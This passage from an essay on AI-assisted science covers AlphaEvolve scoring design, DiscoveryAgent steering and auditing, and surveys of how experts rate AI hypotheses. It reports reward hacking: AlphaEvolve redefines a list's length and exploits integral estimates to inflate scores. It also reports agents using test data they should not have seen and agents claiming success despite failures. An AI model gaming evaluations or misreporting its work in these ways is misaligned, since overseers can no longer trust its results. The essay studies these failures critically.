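A penalty of 0.01 steers the search in the wrong direction. Five hyperplanes that miss 8 edges score better than the complete set of six, and four that miss 38 edges score better than the hoped-for complete set of five. The search would collect incomplete sets while its score kept improving.

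Any penalty above 1 prevents this. One more hyperplane can always slice a missed edge, and it adds only 1 to the total being minimized, which is less than the penalty for leaving the edge unsliced. The lowest possible total therefore belongs to a complete set. This fits the advice of the AlphaEvolve team member, who wanted the penalty "pretty high" so that the search could pass through incomplete sets but would still rank complete ones first.

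With a high penalty, though, a search that keeps only its top candidates may discard the best set of five, which scores 21 at p = 2, in favour of the familiar set of six. An alternative is to fix the number of hyperplanes at five and score only the missed edges, much as Georgiev and colleagues did with the spheres.

The mathematician also warned that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. Soiffer and colleagues ran into this in ten dimensions. Their first search found eight hyperplanes that missed only 6 of 5,120 edges, then made no progress for a long time. They turned to CPro1, a tool in which a language model writes many different search programs from scratch. One of these programs kept raising the weight of any edge that stayed unsliced for long. This worked well on small cubes but still failed in ten dimensions.

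In a different CPro1 run, on a 15-dimensional cube, a good partial solution used the same number for most of its coefficients. Soiffer and colleagues imposed a similar pattern on the weighted search by hand, which left far fewer possibilities to explore. The search then found eight hyperplanes that slice every edge, improving a general bound that had stood since 1971. CPro1 had produced both the weighted search and the pattern, but in separate programs, and people had to combine them.

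### How much the statement matters

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared changing the search method with changing how the problem is stated. In one problem from mathematical analysis, the aim is to make a certain bound as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With a budget of $20 per run, Gideoni and colleagues tried ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and two much simpler methods, one of which just samples many programs and keeps the best. All three also reached 0.3521. They then restated the problem so that it was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

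That is a single problem, but the simple methods also did about as well as ShinkaEvolve on a set of nine. For mathematical problems of this kind, time may well be better spent on the formulation than on the search algorithm.

Advice in the problem statement helps too, though the evidence is weaker. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its earlier best result in all three runs with expert hints and in one of three without them. Six runs are too few to say how large the effect is. Georgiev and colleagues had the impression that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem, and their examples make this believable. In one, AlphaEvolve could not beat a record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until they used their expertise to choose a classical construction and showed it the code. It then reached 2.6390.

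Some hints can't be given on an open problem because they depend on knowing the answer. In another of their experiments, AlphaEvolve reached the size of a known construction only after its users told it that this size was possible.

Users can also get good results without deep knowledge of a field. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues tried, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. His team took a day or two to get comparable results, often outside their own specialities. They were skilled mathematicians who had learned how to set up the tool, and that skill may be different from expertise in the problem.

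### Raising the score without solving the problem

The bee researcher's agent earned a high score by weighing hives in March, and AlphaEvolve's users ran into similar reward hacking all the time. One of the 11 mathematicians found that the system had created a new kind of list and redefined its length. In Python, the language of these programs, a list-like object can return any length its code specifies. If an evaluation function awards a point for each item and relies on that length, a list of 10 items can earn 1,000 points. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them closes the loophole.

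Other loopholes are mathematical. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the evaluation function estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve found highly irregular functions that made the estimates wrong and the scores impossibly high. They would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width.

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) studied a process that repeatedly modifies a badly behaved point on a geometric object. He wanted a formula whose value keeps falling, since that would show that the process must end. Early runs of the search produced formulas that used a count that grew with each step. Such a formula can keep falling whatever happens to the geometry, so Bérczi removed the count from the inputs.

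DeepMind's interface offers two checks before a long run. In a test stage, the user runs the code in a sandbox and looks at the scores and pictures, which exposes obvious mistakes in the set-up. A critique agent then uses a list of hacks the developers had already seen to look for similar weaknesses. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was good at finding the common ones, but they give no counts and acknowledge that the evidence is limited.

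New hacks still appeared regularly during the runs. This isn't surprising, because a test run evaluates a program before any search has pushed it towards a loophole, and a list of known hacks won't include new ones. One participant often thought a run was going well when the program was exploiting a loophole.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness as a "hard gate", so that a wrong answer fails no matter how good it is in other respects. A hard gate left the hyperplane search without direction, but a score can combine one with partial credit. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) gave almost no credit to programs that broke the basic rules of one problem, and graded only the rest. On another problem, where complete solutions were rare, he also rewarded partial progress. For the hyperplanes, a malformed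 hyperplane should fail outright, while a missed edge should only lower the score. Deciding which faults should fail an answer and which should only lower its score takes knowledge of the problem.

A formula can get a perfect score and still be wrong. One of Bérczi's formulas passed all 71 of his test cases, and he based a conjecture on it. He then found a counterexample, enlarged the test set to 100 harder cases, and ran the search again to get a formula that passed those.

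### Discovering the goal by running experiments

Most of the mathematicians in the DeepMind study typed a short description, let an AI assistant draft the code, and corrected what it produced. They rarely wrote a careful specification first. A typical participant launched several short runs, adjusting the set-up after each, before committing to a run of several days. Bäuerle and colleagues call this *intentmaking*, which means discovering and refining a goal by working with the system. They contrast it with ordinary AI-assisted programming, in which people mostly know what they want and only need to communicate it.

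They also distinguish two simultaneous kinds of experiment. In *domain experimentation* the expert learns about the problem, and in *instrument experimentation* the expert learns how the AI system behaves, just as a scientist has to calibrate a microscope as well as look through it. In the hyperplane conversation, the remark about 99 percent concerned the geometry and the remark about sparse rewards concerned the tool. A user has to keep the two kinds apart when a score stops rising, because the cause could be either that there is nothing better to find or that the score is badly designed.

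The behaviour is well documented, but it doesn't fully establish the claim about goals. Hundreds of restarts could also mean that the experts knew what they wanted and struggled to code it. The mathematician with the redefined list presumably knew all along what "length" meant. Bérczi's work on the geometric process is a better example of a goal that changed. Between runs he revised his definition of a suitable formula to allow the formula's value to stay level for a long time before falling. He writes that most of the project's time went into this kind of revision rather than tuning the model.

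The study has other weaknesses. Participants picked their own problems, probably ones that suited the tool. No comparison group used a different interface or worked without AlphaEvolve, so nobody can say how much the repeated reformulation improved the results. The researchers had built the system they were assessing and were available to help throughout. Participants also faced no strict limits on computing, and someone paying for each run might plan more and experiment less.

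Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could now use the system. Most of them won't be able to consult its developers, but Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes an AI assistant that advises users on whether a problem is suitable and how to write the evaluation function.

### When there is no score

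All of this works only if a computer can check an answer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in the parts of science that have evaluators, such as algorithms and proofs. Checking also has to be fast, which rules out anything like the fish oil trial.

One response is to build a substitute score from things a computer can estimate. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a system that automates part of this work. A user might ask for a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to manufacture. One agent turns the request into measurable objectives, another writes the scoring functions, and a third searches for candidates that score well. A fourth examines the results, and the system revises the objectives and repeats the cycle. This moves some intentmaking from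 the expert to the machine. It also creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a molecule can score well on estimated safety and still be poisonous. Someone who knows the chemistry has to judge whether the objectives still describe a useful drug.

A language model can do the scoring instead, but this is risky in a long search. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. Human ratings are harder to exploit but far too slow for thousands of candidates, and Si and colleagues found that an idea's ratings can fall substantially once someone carries out the idea. Without a score, an expert can still state the question precisely and rule out known dead ends, but has to personally read the results and decide where the search should go next.

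## Redirecting an investigation while it runs

In DiscoveryAgent, the agent works alone on one hypothesis at a time, and the scientist can redirect it between hypotheses. This is a middle course between approving every step and waiting for the final report, two other ways an expert could judge an agent's work without a score.

### One round of work

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a computational biologist who used the system to analyze data from human immune cells. Earlier researchers had turned down thousands of genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The biologist wanted to use these measurements to learn about genes linked to autoimmune disease.

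In each round, a "director" agent splits the test of one hypothesis into smaller tasks, up to 25 in this study, and passes them to other agents that write code or search papers and databases. It usually starts with the most direct test, then looks for other explanations and checks whether the result holds up.

The findings then go into a *memory report*, a running summary in ordinary language. One agent merges the new findings into the old report without dropping any detail. A second marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk of losing information, and a third makes only the low-risk cuts. The system clears the director's conversation after each round, so the next round depends on this report for earlier findings.

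Another agent reads the memory report and offers several new hypotheses, each with a reason and a test plan. The scientist can select one, edit it, ask for others, or replace them all with a new one. The scientist can also attach general guidance, such as to avoid causal language. The director then receives the chosen hypothesis, with instructions to stick to it.

The early rounds of the immune cell study ruled out several ideas, including that the likely disease genes influence more genes than their neighbours on the chromosome do. In Round 5 the system proposed that disease genes are often "relays", which respond to many genes and also influence many. The data supported this, and a later reanalysis found that the odds of a link to autoimmune disease were about 2.4 times as high for relays as for other genes.

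The biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student, and often had to edit the proposed hypotheses heavily before they addressed a meaningful biological question. An economist who used the system to study home insurance wanted only a description, but it kept trying to draw conclusions about causes, and the economist had to correct it round after round.

### A steered run and an unsteered run

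The same team compared steered and unsteered runs on a task with a measurable answer, predicting the effects of protein mutations. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and replacing one of them may or may not stop the protein from working. The data came from 217 sets of laboratory measurements. Both runs could learn from about 555,000 measured mutations, and the team tested the resulting models on about 141,000 others.

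The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the mutations, from most to least harmful, with the measured order. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Without steering, the system took scores from existing models that had not been trained on these measurements and worked out how much weight to give each. In the steered run, a machine learning scientist with experience of proteins told it to model the effects of mutations directly. It trained a new model on the measured effects, using 98 features that included the chemical change, the protein's structure and the scores of an existing model. A model like this can learn how features combine. For example, replacing an amino acid with a bulky one might do little harm on a protein's surface but a lot in its tightly packed core.

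The steered model had a median correlation of 0.551, against 0.531 for the unsteered one, and did better on 134 of the 217 tests. The gain was small. The unsteered model already beat all but one of 106 existing predictors, and so did the steered one.

A gap this consistent across 217 tests is unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows only that one finished model is better than the other. The comparison includes only one scientist and one steered run. A second unsteered run might have found the same method, and another scientist might have steered the system in a worse direction.

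The two runs differed in more than steering. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the code in eight of the steered run's eleven rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all of it in the unsteered run. The steered run also had a larger budget at the end. On the same task, a simpler coding agent scored 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That difference of 0.025 could be chance, but it is larger than the 0.020 difference between the steered and unsteered runs. The scientist's instruction clearly changed the method, but it is unknown how much of the 0.020 it accounts for.

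There may also have been less need for steering here than in the economist's study. An agent that predicts mutations can check its own progress against data it has held back, but the economist's agent could not have learned from any score that the economist wanted a description.

### Why the scientist needs a readable record

A scientist who chooses the next hypothesis has to trust the account of the previous rounds. In Round 3 of the immune cell study, the system had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names. It put all genes whose names began with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense. The mistake undermined the round's conclusion, but the team discovered it only in an audit after the run.

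DiscoveryAgent saves its state, code and data after every task. *Audit agents*, which are separate from the agents doing the research, can search these records and answer questions such as where a number came from. If this exposes a mistake, the scientist can return to the last state saved before it and continue from there. Inspecting the records also showed that agents had used test data they should not have seen.

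To test whether audit agents help people find errors, the team wrote a paper about an unfinished version of the unsteered protein run and planted 36 errors in it. They randomly divided eight reviewers into two groups of four and gave everyone an hour. One group had the paper and the code, and the other also had the saved records and an audit agent. Reviewers with an audit agent found an average of 3.50 planted errors, while the others averaged 0.25, or one error among the four of them.

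The instructions barred the code-only group from using any AI tools, so the experiment can't separate the value of the record from the value of an AI assistant. An ordinary coding assistant might have closed much of the gap between the groups. With four people per group, one unusually good reviewer could change their group's average a lot. Even the reviewers with an audit agent missed about nine in ten of the planted errors.

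Another test gives better evidence that the record itself helps, because an AI auditor checked claims both with and without it. The team took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on variable stars and altered half of them to make them false, and the auditor tried to find the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the auditor misses false claims or flags true ones.

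That test covers reports that misstate what the system did. With the gene families, the record was accurate but the method was wrong. Someone has to know enough biology to ask how the system defined a family to catch that kind of error.

### Four projects with little steering

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to have language models take four machine learning projects from idea to finished paper with as little human help as possible, but three failed.

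The first project was about AI players of the card game Hanabi that could adapt to an unfamiliar partner's way of signalling. The agent kept returning to an outdated version of the game's software, even after being told to use another. It also reduced a complex method to a quick prototype, and the project never got past this stage.

The second project combined a model of an unpredictable environment with a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. Training completed less than 1 percent of its steps in an hour, so the agent replaced the tree search, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard method. The test was also too easy to show whether the new method was better than the one it was meant to beat, because both avoided nearly every failure.

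In the third project, a model was meant to learn about its environment from another model's interpretation of images instead of from the pixels. The agent rebuilt an existing system as a baseline, but fed it zeros instead of the real rewards. The baseline performed 95 percent below its established level, which made the comparison worthless.

The fourth project tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they disagreed. The method worked badly, and an agent in charge of revisions changed the research question to why it failed. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, and the detector classified prompts with consistent answers as harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper.

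The fourth project shows that an agent can redirect itself productively, but people still guided the work. They chose the ideas, picked the fourth because it looked feasible, and stopped most of the failing experiments themselves. They also spotted meaningless output in the fourth project that the agents had missed.

Steering between rounds would probably have helped with some of these failures. A scientist who read a report on the second project could have seen that the tree search was gone and asked for a harder test. The zeros in the third project were in the code, where someone who only chooses hypotheses would be unlikely to look. These projects can't serve as a control group for DiscoveryAgent because they used older models on different problems. Four projects are also too few to show how common each failure is.

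### Trees of ideas

DiscoveryAgent tests one hypothesis after another. *MOOSE-Copilot* (An and Yang, 2026) instead shows the scientist a tree of hypotheses, in which each branch adds an idea from another paper. The scientist can steer the system by supplying a starting idea, choosing which hypothesis to develop and whether to broaden or refine it, and writing comments that the system uses to revise a hypothesis.

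An and Yang tested this on 51 published papers by measuring how much of each paper's real hypothesis the system recovered. When the system ranked its own hypotheses and refined the best, it recovered 12.7 percent. Choosing a better hypothesis raised this to 18.3 percent. One round of ordinary feedback then raised it to 22.0 percent, and three further rounds added nothing. With stronger feedback, it reached 23.1 percent after one round and 27.0 percent after four.

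The quality of the feedback therefore mattered more than the quantity. However, the "expert" in this test was a language model that could see the published hypothesis and was told not to reveal it, so An and Yang treat the results as an upper bound. A real expert doesn't know the answer and will sometimes choose the wrong branch.

An agent can also use a tree to redirect itself. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EpiCompass, a system that checks every hypothesis against every experiment so far. It labels each result as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it or irrelevant to it, and the language model uses these labels to divide confidence among the hypotheses.

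In one benchmark, agents have to discover altered laws of physics. Suppose an agent thinks that a force weakens with the square of the distance, but doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The tree records the conflict, and a new branch resolves it with the hypothesis that the force weakens with the cube of the distance. The agent has to review the whole tree before giving a final answer.

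On this benchmark, EpiCompass raised the share of correct laws from 46.6 to 60.9 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The share of runs in which the agent kept believing a hypothesis despite recognising conflicting evidence fell from 15.7 to 9.5 percent, while the share in which it explored too few possibilities fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 percent. The tree seems to have helped the agent more with giving up wrong ideas than with finding new directions, so a person could still help by suggesting them. Yu and colleagues did not test human steering, and all their problems had a correct answer.

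### How often to intervene

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied how much humans were involved in a system that takes machine learning projects from idea to paper. They tried seven arrangements on the same ten topics. A generated paper passed if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| When a person intervened | Valid papers | Mean score | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
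| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| At six key decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the end of each phase | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Intervening at six key decisions produced the best papers, and approving every stage worked hardly better than having three checkpoints. On one topic, without help, the system wrote a complete paper comparing eight ways of testing a model, although all eight had produced identical zeros. In the six-decision version, the human guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper had real differences to report.

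Liu and colleagues suggest that routine approvals did harm by adding noise, but they didn't test this explanation. The advantage is less certain than the mean scores suggest, since seven passes out of ten against five could easily be luck. When they ran the unaided system three times per topic and kept the best paper, its mean score rose to 5.62, so repeated runs alone gave part of the benefit. They also report the number of interventions in the six-decision version as 6 in one place and 19 in another, which makes it hard to say how much of a person's time it took.

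A longer project shows more clearly how requiring approval can slow work. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry in a competition to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. The organisers would score two entries a day. At first the researcher had to approve each entry, and the AI agents held entries back until one looked clearly better, so the team got only one official score in a week.

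The researcher's most valuable contribution was noticing that one of the six measures in the official score had been zero for every entry. That measure gave no credit for any error above a fixed threshold, so it could not show whether the search was getting closer, much like the search for hyperplanes that rejected every incomplete set. The system began to track the underlying error as well, and the largest gain of the month followed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the researcher's reading of the official scores helped more than suggestions about methods, and that steering took only a few short messages a day. They had one campaign and no unsteered run to compare it with, so their conclusion comes from tracing what happened after each message.

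They also found that explicit rules lasted once the researcher had stated them, while judgements about where to spend effort had to be repeated. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of agents in materials science, makes a similar distinction when it counts human interventions. People had to correct its agents only once for disrupting others' work on shared computers, because the correction was saved as an instruction. Choosing the goal, changing direction and deciding when to stop remained human work in every run. A laboratory that counts both kinds of intervention together will overestimate how much attention later runs need.

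Too much intervention can also narrow the search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), researchers asked their agent for bolder hypotheses and gave five possible directions as examples. The agent then tried versions of all five. *Pando* (2026) logs 22 human inputs to a research agent over about 25 hours. The most useful input was a general nudge to try radical approaches. It ended a stretch of minor adjustments, and the agent came up with the successful approach itself. Encouraging a specific technique that the agent had already given low priority didn't help.

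People also get tired of approving an AI's actions. The astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent found that letting it work on its own between rounds reduced "approval fatigue" and left time to inspect the evidence and consult colleagues.

Some systems try to reduce how much attention they need from people by choosing when to ask for input. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) can pause when the possible next steps are incompatible, when the hypothesis is well supported, or when more work would add little. These are sensible times to pause, but the agent has to judge its own progress correctly to recognize them. The agents in Trehan and Chopra's projects repeatedly reported success despite obvious failures, and an agent that wrongly classifies its work as successful is unlikely to ask for help. It is therefore probably worth interrupting the investigation at a few fixed points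 so that a person can look at the actual results.

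## How well experts sort good leads from bad

Someone who reviews an agent's results also has to decide which leads to drop. Suppose a run produces 1,000 leads, of which 10 are good, and an expert keeps 80 percent of the good leads and 20 percent of the bad ones. The expert has judged 80 percent of the leads correctly, but has kept 198 bad leads and 8 good ones. Only 3.9 percent of the 206 leads the laboratory gets to test are good.

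### Why rejecting bad leads matters most

| Filter | Good leads left | Bad leads left | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Keeps 80% of good, 20% of bad | 8 | 198 | 3.9% |
| Keeps 100% of good, 20% of bad | 10 | 198 | 4.8% |
| Keeps 80% of good, 2% of bad | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Keeps 40% of good, 2% of bad | 4 | 20 | 17% |

An expert who never missed a good lead would raise the share only to 4.8 percent. An expert who still missed two good leads in ten, but kept only 2 percent of the bad ones, would raise it to about 29 percent. The general formula is

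share good = b × k / (b × k + (1 − b) × e)

where b is the base rate, k is the share of good leads that the expert keeps, and e is the share of bad leads that the expert keeps by mistake. When b is small, the result depends almost entirely on k divided by e. Raising k from 0.8 to 1 increases that ratio by a quarter, while cutting e from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies it by ten.

A stricter expert will usually lose some good leads too. In the last row of the table, the expert throws away six of the ten good leads, but good leads still make up 17 percent of those kept. That loss is worth accepting if each test is as expensive as the fish oil trial, but not if an agent can test a lead in minutes. Even a strict expert will keep mostly bad leads when good ones are very rare. Preiss and Stevenson found that about one in 2,000 of their linked pairs later appeared in print. At that rate, even with the filter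 that keeps 2 percent of the bad leads, only 2 percent of the remaining leads would be good.

A second opinion helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If a second expert is as good as the first and their errors are independent, the leads that both approve include on average 6.4 good ones and about 40 bad ones, which raises the share of good leads from 3.9 to about 14 percent. If the second expert repeats every mistake of the first, the share stays at 3.9 percent. If the second copies the first on a random half of the leads and judges the other half independently, the share rises to only 5.7 percent.

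Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. When a model graded the others' answers, it accepted any mistake it would have made itself, so it gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from its own company.

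Exam questions differ from research leads, and some wrong options are more tempting than others. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar problem with grading by written criteria. LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper kind of automated judge, agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and passing cases from one kind to the other helped little.

Adding more models runs into a limit, which a formula in Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, makes precise. They apply it to repeated studies of one question, but it works for judges as well. Suppose n judges score a lead, each with error variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The error variance of their average score is

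σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

More judges shrink the second part but not the first. Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the n judges are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/ρ, which is five. (The 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement.) A human expert can add more than another model if the expert's errors are different, but only if the expert is also good at rejecting.

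### A survey of 5,259 scientists

Bao and colleagues' findings come mostly from a survey in which scientists judged hypotheses generated by AI models about problems the scientists had worked on themselves. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers made public before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's hypotheses and, separately, its central puzzle and some background. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too similar to the paper's hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses per paper as its authors had proposed.

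Each author received five model-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper, selected to be as different as possible. After passing a short test on the definitions, the author rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. Bao and colleagues invited about 112,000 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

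The response rate was low, at 6 percent. Those who answered resembled those who didn't in age, publications, citations and earlier work involving AI, but they may still have felt differently about AI. Authors are also unusual judges because they know the puzzle better than almost anyone and have already committed themselves to an answer.

### Few models predicted that nothing would happen

Bao and colleagues counted a null hypothesis only if it was a real prediction, by a human author or a model, that an effect is absent. They excluded the formal nulls that accompany nearly every statistical test, whether or not anyone believes them. In one of their examples, the question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because hostility between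 parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility, and o3's was that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were.

In a sample of 10,000 papers, the authors proposed at least one null hypothesis in 103. Of the 18 models tested on this sample, Llama 3.1 8B proposed one for the most papers, 33, and o1 and o3-mini for the fewest, one each. In the wider collection, when the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did so in 91 percent of cases. Giving the models the paper's whole introduction made no consistent difference, and an agent that could search the web did no better. The gap between authors and models was about the same for 10,000 journal articles from 2026, which were too recent for the models to have learned from.

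The comparison isn't entirely even, since the authors again had experience that the models lacked. The prompt also asked for "publishable" hypotheses, which may have discouraged the models from proposing null results, since these are hard to publish. But the authors faced the same pressure from journals and still proposed more null results than the models did.

Bao and colleagues suspect that models rarely propose nulls because the literature they learn from contains so few. The later training that teaches models to follow instructions could also be the cause. They compared three small models before and after that training. Two proposed 71 and 91 percent fewer nulls afterwards, but the third proposed 3 percent more, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the training is responsible.

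A good null hypothesis can save a lot of work. If the bee researcher had seen the hypothesis that ivy makes no difference once mite numbers are equal, she might have checked it against her records before moving forty hives. She could also ask a model for such hypotheses, though Bao and colleagues doubt that prompting alone would produce good ones.

The models did better on variety. Bao and colleagues measured this with software that turns each hypothesis into a point, placing hypotheses with similar meanings close together. Models that answer directly tended to propose similar hypotheses. Hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were spread about as widely as those from the human authors. Hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies' models, so adding a second company's model may increase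 variety less than switching to a reasoning model.

A set of hypotheses that is varied in this sense can still consist largely of bridge ideas, because two hypotheses about different genes can lie far apart even if both make the same sort of claim. The reasoning models also rarely proposed nulls, doing so in at most 5 of the 10,000 papers.

Bao and colleagues then looked for a similar shortage of null results in published work. They searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, from 2010 to 2025, for statements of no effect or no difference. On average, 74 percent of the medical abstracts and 77 percent of the social science ones contained no such statement. That share had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine, where AI is more common. After the release, the subject matter of both fields also moved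 away from its 2010 centre faster than before, and in medicine it became less spread out.

This is weak evidence about the effect of AI on ideas. A null statement in an abstract may report a result instead of a prediction, and human readers could not reliably tell the two apart. Many of the medical studies published in 2023 must have begun before ChatGPT existed. Bao and colleagues did rule out the possibility that AI editing removes null statements. When they had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the share of null statements did not change.

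### Which hypotheses scientists wanted to pursue

Bao and colleagues used regression to estimate how much scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis changed with one factor when the others stayed the same. For the ratings, they compared hypotheses that the same scientist saw, so harsh and generous raters don't distort the estimates.

| Difference | Change in willingness (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|
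| One point more probable | +0.31 |
| One point more feasible | +0.13 |
| One point more novel | +0.12 |
| 0.1 closer to the scientist's own hypotheses | +0.13 |
| Most cited scientist in a field, compared with the least cited | −0.16 |
| Biology, compared with social science | +0.12 |
| Chemistry, compared with social science | +0.16 |
| Medicine, compared with social science | +0.23 |

Probability affected scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis much more than novelty did. According to the estimates, a scientist would be about 0.76 points more willing to pursue a hypothesis rated 8 for probability and 4 for novelty than one with those ratings reversed. This is a little odd, because the top of the probability scale was for hypotheses that are very likely true even without a test, so the respondents leaned towards the ideas that least needed testing. The bee researcher, by contrast,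 passed over her most probable lead. Still, a safe idea can be a reasonable choice for someone who needs a result by the end of a grant.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these as more probable and feasible but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them even when the regression controlled for those ratings. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single factor, but that ranking depends on the units. Their coefficient of 1.28 is for a full unit on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and five hypotheses about the same puzzle are unlikely to differ by that much. The coefficient for probability is about 50 times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), compared with 11 times for similarity, so probability explains more of the differences in willingness.

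Experts can prefer familiar work for practical reasons, not just out of bias. They already have the equipment, data and skills for it, so a familiar idea is easier for them to test. But if every expert in a field selects leads this way, unfamiliar ones may never be tested.

More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as less senior scientists did. The average effect is small, and most of it comes from social scientists. When Bao and colleagues let the effect vary by field, the most cited social scientists were 0.51 points less willing than the least cited. The difference was about 0.12 points in medicine and less than 0.1 in biology and chemistry.

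It isn't clear that senior scientists were reluctant because the hypotheses came from AI. The survey included no hypotheses written by people, so senior scientists might have been just as reluctant to take up a colleague's suggestion. Many have full schedules and several years of work already planned, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that willingness may reflect a scientist's resources and constraints. They also found that past work involving AI made no detectable difference to willingness, which suggests that familiarity with AI matters little.

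Social scientists were the least willing overall, and gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Willingness hardly differed between fields among the least cited third of scientists, but among the most cited third, medical scientists were 0.37 points more willing than social scientists. Bao and colleagues think models do worse in social science because it has several competing schools of thought, so a hypothesis that suits one school may seem wrong to another. They also checked whether the models had seen too little social science text, but found that its phrases were at least as common in a large sample of training text as those of biology and chemistry. This makes their explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

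All the raters knew that the hypotheses were AI-generated. The invitation said that some scientists in a trial run had found such ideas plausible but vague, and the consent page warned that some of the hypotheses might be weak on purpose. These warnings may have lowered the ratings, but comparisons between hypotheses are safer because everyone received them. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier, and each generated its hypotheses in one attempt, without revising them after criticism.

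### An earlier survey with a small blind test

In January 2024, Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had 110 research group leaders, colleagues of Krenn's in Germany's Max Planck Society, rate 4,451 ideas that GPT-4 had written for them (*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, 2024). The ideas averaged 2.40 out of 5. The lowest mark was the most common, but only 37 percent of the ideas received it, not most of them as Quanta Magazine reported.

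Each idea was for a collaboration between the person rating it and another researcher. Some prompts included a pair of concepts, one from each researcher, that software predicted would lead to highly cited work. Ideas from these prompts had an average rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for prompts with a random pair and 2.41 for prompts with just the titles of the two researchers' papers. Choosing concepts for their predicted citations therefore did not make the ideas more interesting and may have made them slightly less so.

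Raters were less interested when the other researcher's field was further from their own. This fits the preference for familiar ideas that Bao and colleagues found two years later, but Gu and Krenn note that they can't separate such a preference from a dislike of interdisciplinary work.

They also ran a small comparison in which the raters did not know who had written each idea. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 ideas for six group leaders in fields related to physics, with ten minutes for each and no internet. The students' ideas had an average rating of 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for the newer GPT-5.2, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Low ratings may therefore be as typical of quick ideas from outsiders as of ideas from AI. But six raters are too few to show that people and models are equally good, and a student with a month to think might have done much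 better.

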